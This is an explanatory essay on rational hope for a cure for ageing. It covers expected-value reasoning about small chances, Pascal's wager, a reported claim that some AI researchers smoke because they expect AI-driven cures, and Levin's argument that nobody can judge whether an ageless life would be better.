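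In her book *How We Hope*, the philosopher Adrienne Martin compares two cancer patients, Alan and Bess. According to Stonestreet's review, also titled *How We Hope*, both have joined an early drug trial that they know has a 1 per cent chance of helping them. Both badly want to be cured, but Alan says he joined mainly to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1 per cent chance. Bess seems to hope more, although she and Alan want a cure equally and agree on the odds. In Martin's view, this is because Bess thinks a 1 per cent chance is enough to let her treat her wish for a cure as a reason to make plans and stay optimistic, which she can do without misjudging the odds.

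Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, begins with people who would like a life-extending drug to arrive before they reach their sixties, and think it might. He says they are not yet pinning their hopes on it, which would require acting as if the drug were coming, or at least had a good chance of coming. He compares this to precaution, as when a homeowner believes a builder's quote of $100,000 but may plan as if the work will cost $110,000. A hopeful person likewise sets aside her actual estimate of the odds so that she doesn't lose heart. Pettit says she isn't deceiving herself, because she can admit what she is doing.

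This kind of hope suits a researcher better than it suits Martin. A biologist whose project has a 10 per cent chance of success may need to ignore the odds to work hard enough to have even that chance. But if Martin acts as if a cure were likely, he fails to pay into his pension and does nothing to bring the cure closer.

### When does hope become irrational?

Adrienne Martin thinks hope can go wrong in two ways. A person may give the outcome a higher probability than the evidence supports, or may act on hope in ways that work against their own aims. The 60-year-old Martin could correct the first mistake and still make the second. If he lowered his credence in a cure to 0.12 but stayed out of his pension scheme because he hoped for one, he would risk poverty at 85, which he also wants to avoid.

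Philosophers disagree about whether rational hope also needs some minimum probability. Darrel Moellendorf thinks it does, although in *Hope and Reasons* he argues that hope responds to evidence differently from belief. The question hardly matters at a probability of 0.12, but it might for a woman of 90 who hopes to benefit from a cure herself. It seems better to judge her hope by what it leads her to do than by any fixed number. Her hope does no harm if she enjoys reading about new experiments, but it does great harm if she sells her house to pay for infusions of young blood plasma.

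Doctors face a harder version of this problem when a patient's hope rests on conviction, religious or otherwise. Clarke, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned hope and conviction in healthcare*, point out that such hope can lead patients to agree to procedures. Libertarians would let a patient choose for any reason, but others would not. Even hope that rests on accurate information can have bad effects. *Wanting to pull clouds*, a study of the psychology of hope, links hope to passivity, excuse-making and wishful thinking.

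### Acting on low odds

Martin's pension is a fairly easy case because wrongly stopping his payments would hurt him much more than needlessly continuing them. Suppose that going without a pension will hurt him ten times as much as he gains by spending the money now if no cure comes, and that the pension will be useless to him if one does. Stopping the payments then makes sense only if he thinks a cure is more than 90% likely. The threshold should be even higher, since he would still have some use for savings if he never aged.

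An insurer that pays people an income for life has the opposite worry, because it loses money if they live longer than expected. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* reprints a passage in which Olshansky and colleagues say that forecasts of radical life extension have already affected the finances of several industries. If the insurer and Martin both have a credence of 0.12 in a cure, the insurer should keep some extra money in reserve, while Martin should plan as if no cure were coming.

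A small chance can also justify spending on research. Ageing plays a part in roughly 100,000 deaths a day worldwide. Suppose a $10 billion programme had a 1 per cent chance of bringing a cure forward by a year. If everyone received the cure at once, a year's head start would postpone about 36.5 million deaths. The programme would postpone 365,000 deaths on average, at about $27,000 each. American regulators routinely impose rules that cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent, so a government could reasonably pay for this programme despite a 99 per cent chance of failure.

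### What is a 5 per cent chance worth?

A similar calculation works for one person. Suppose a woman of 40 expects to live another 40 years without a cure, and gives a 5 per cent chance to a cure that would add 500 more. That chance adds 25 years to her life expectancy (0.05 × 500). A habit that cuts the chance by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 per cent, removes 2.5 of those years, as well as any it takes off her ordinary lifespan.

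The possibility of a cure should make her somewhat more careful, but not timid. If she ignores it, a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying today shortens her life by about a day and a half on average. If she counts the 25 extra years, the same risk shortens it by about 2.4 days. She has more reason to give up motorcycling, but she can still drive to see her friends.

Expected years are only a rough guide to what she should want. She might prefer a certain 20 extra years to a 5 per cent chance of 500, perhaps because she most wants to see her children grow up. It is also hard to defend 5 per cent over any other figure. Olshansky and colleagues write that "it is difficult to justify any numerical estimate" of how treatments not yet developed will affect life expectancy.

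She can partly avoid this problem by trying several figures. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is worth half a year, and at 20 per cent it is worth 100 years. Some decisions are the same across that range. Wearing a seat belt and treating high blood pressure are worthwhile even if no cure comes. Spending her savings on an unproven treatment might look sensible at 20 per cent and foolish at 0.1 per cent, so she should be suspicious if she chooses the higher figure just before buying it.

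### Is this just Pascal's wager?

A reader commenting on the Fight Aging! article calls the case for supporting research and looking after one's health "a Pascal's wager of sorts". The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, however unlikely the reward is. The reader's argument is better than the comparison suggests, because it doesn't depend on a vast reward. People who look after their health usually gain some good years even if no cure arrives.

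The woman's calculation is more vulnerable, because it does multiply a small chance by a very large reward. Suppose a stranger offers her a pill that he says will let her live for a trillion years, in return for her life savings. If she thinks there is one chance in a billion that he is right, the pill is worth 1,000 expected years, 40 times as much as a 5 per cent chance of 500. If she hesitates, he can promise a quadrillion. Any method that implies she should pay is flawed, and a critic can fairly ask why she should trust it when the reward is 500 years.

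Some philosophers reply that there is a ceiling on how valuable a life can be. If extending a life could never be worth more than 200 ordinary years, the stranger's pill would be worth about six seconds, while a 5 per cent chance of a cure could still be worth up to ten years. The drawback is that someone near the ceiling would hardly care whether she lived for 10,000 years or a million, even if every year were as good as the last.

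Others would ignore very small chances. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century that people should treat anything less likely than about 1 in 10,000 as impossible. That was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, which Buffon thought no man of that age worried about. Under this rule, a person would ignore the pill but not the 5 per cent chance. But small risks add up, so someone who ignored a 1 in 20,000 daily risk of a fatal crash would have about a 42 per cent chance of dying in one within 30 years.

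It seems more promising to question the one-in-a-billion chance. The stranger can say "quadrillion" as easily as "trillion", so the woman should trust the larger promise less. If her credence falls a thousandfold when his promise grows a thousandfold, he gains nothing by promising more. Equally remote possibilities also count against taking the pill, such as the chance that it kills her shortly before a real cure arrives. Pascal's critics similarly argued that a different god might punish people for betting on his.

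Under all these replies, a 5 per cent chance of a cure is still worth taking seriously. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. But the objection applies to someone who admits the odds of a cure are one in a million and still says the prize justifies any sacrifice.

Pascal also wanted his gambler to become a believer, and recommended going to Mass as a way to acquire faith. The woman has no reason to make herself believe in a cure. She can give up smoking for the sake of a 5 per cent chance that a cure will reach her in time, and still expect that none will.

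### Do AI researchers smoke because they expect a cure?

Some AI researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion about smoking, according to Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. On the American programme *Face the Nation* on 11 October 2026 (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he said that "so many AI researchers have started smoking" to show one another how much they believe in AI (quoted in Gruber, *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, 2026). They expect AI to cure cancer, he said, so a cigarette shows that "my chips are all in". He called this a "mass psychosis" and said that many people building AI had made a god of it.

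Sankar named nobody and, according to *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), gave no evidence. The closest thing to an example is Avi Schiffmann, a founder rather than a researcher, who runs a company that makes a wearable AI device. He said that by the time a smoker gets lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that". The excuse is old. Gruber links to a 13-year-old article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, about a man who drinks five Diet Cokes a day and hopes doctors are working on a cure for whatever he is getting.

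Smoking in Silicon Valley has simpler explanations. *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions that cigarette breaks help founders meet investors, that smoking makes them stand out among health enthusiasts, and that some workers come from countries where it is still common. Young people elsewhere may be taking it up too. *The data say smoking is down. The vibes say something else* (Feltman, Kovac and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts see social media, stress and changing attitudes as possible causes. Sankar's story is so far only his own anecdote about unnamed people, and he used it to argue that worries about AI safety are a kind of theology.

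Even if some researchers smoke for this reason, a rational expectation that AI will cure cancer doesn't justify it. In the United States, cancer accounts for only a little over a third of the deaths that smoking causes. Most of the rest come from heart disease, strokes and lung diseases such as emphysema. If a 30-year-old researcher expected AI to cure those as well within a few years, and was right, she would run only a small risk by smoking until then. But she would need to be nearly certain of the date, and nicotine is addictive, so she might find it hard to stop if the cure were late.

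Smoking out of faith in much longer lives makes even less sense. A long-running study of British doctors found that, among men born in the 1920s, 43 per cent of smokers died between the ages of 35 and 69, compared with 15 per cent of men who had never smoked. If escape velocity arrived when such a man was 70, smoking would have cut his chance of reaching it by about a third. That is a loss of about 8 expected years for someone with a 5 per cent chance of 500 extra years, and about 150 for someone who put the chance at 90 per cent.

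A sacrifice is a good sign of sincerity only if sincere people lose less by making it than pretenders do. Smoking is therefore a poor sign of belief in longevity escape velocity, because a sincere believer would lose more by it than a pretender would. It also isn't an act of faith in Buchak's sense, because it doesn't turn out better than not smoking even if a cure for ageing is on its way.

Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the prize for restoring muscles, brains and immune systems, gave advice that fits the belief much better. TechSpot reports that in 2025 he told people not to die "from something stupid" before 2030, because he expects longevity escape velocity after that. His date may well be wrong, but following the advice requires little sacrifice, and people who avoid cigarettes and car crashes benefit whether or not a cure comes.

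### Can anyone know that an ageless life would be better?

All these calculations depend on the assumption that the extra years would be worth having. Levin (2024) argues in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* that nobody can judge whether they would be. Levin sets aside whether a cure is feasible and concludes that it would be irrational for governments to prioritise agelessness or for individuals to choose it in the belief that it would be better.

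Levin's argument about governments draws on the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people can know only things they could experience in space and time. Levin reasons that we can conceive of our own existence only as finite, so we can't grasp a life that begins and never ends. Phrases such as "perpetual youth" seem meaningful only because they negate something familiar. If nobody can grasp an ageless existence, nobody can compare it with an ordinary one, and a government has no rational basis for spending scarce money on it. Levin applies the same standard to opponents of life extension such as Kass and the philosopher Hans Jonas, who call mortality a blessing but can't make the comparison either.

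For individuals, Levin uses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes what she cares about. One of Paul's examples is becoming a vampire. Friends who have done it may say it is wonderful, but a human still can't work out how good it would be for her. At most, she can choose it to find out. Levin thinks agelessness is even harder to choose rationally, because nobody has tried it and it would alter one of the basic conditions of human life.

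The Kantian argument works better against immortality than against a cure for ageing. Levin acknowledges that accidents could still kill people who never aged, but then treats "ageless" and "immortal" as interchangeable. At the death rates of Americans in their twenties, people who never aged would live about 1,000 years on average. Levin also accepts that people can understand a life that is merely longer than usual, and gives an average of 90 years as an example. It is hard to see why a life should become unintelligible somewhere between 90 and 1,000 years.

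Paul's problem looks less serious if people can judge one healthy year at a time. A woman of 90 with the health of a 40-year-old would only have to decide whether she wanted another healthy year, not whether she wanted nine more centuries, and she would already know what healthy years are like. Under de Grey's plan, she would need new stem cells about every ten years, so she could reconsider each time. Eventually she could also ask people older than herself what living that long was like.

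This is a good reply on behalf of individuals, but some difficulties remain. A person might value each new year by the standards she had at the time, while those standards gradually changed into ones that would have appalled her younger self. But ordinary lives carry the same risk, and few people think a 20-year-old should refuse to reach 60 because her politics might change.

Levin also argues that ending ageing would change the rest of people's lives, because knowing that time is short helps them commit to a career or a marriage. Even the first ageless year might therefore feel different. That is possible, but healthy 25-year-olds usually think of death as very distant, and they still fall in love and train as doctors.

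The reply also depends on being able to stop treatment. A permanent genetic change would be much more like becoming a vampire. Even with repeated treatments, anyone who wanted to stop would have to choose to start ageing again, a decision nobody faces now.

Judging year by year helps a government less, because its decision affects a whole society, which can't easily try agelessness for a year and then go back. A contented 90-year-old can't tell the government what would happen if dictators never grew old or if few people had children. But if Levin is right that nobody can tell which existence is better, that uncertainty is no reason to prefer the present one. A government could fund the research so that people would later have the choice.

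Levin's most practical complaint, which doesn't depend on Kant, is that governments neglect better education and cleaner water, even though these would certainly improve people's lives at low cost. Rough numbers can help with this question of priorities. Charities that hand out mosquito nets can save a child from malaria for about $5,000, and the child gains perhaps 60 years. The imaginary research programme cost about $27,000 for each death postponed, so it would have to give each person about 325 extra years to do as much good per dollar. The research would be the better use of the money if it gave each person 500 extra years, but the nets would be better if no extension could be worth more than 200 ordinary years.
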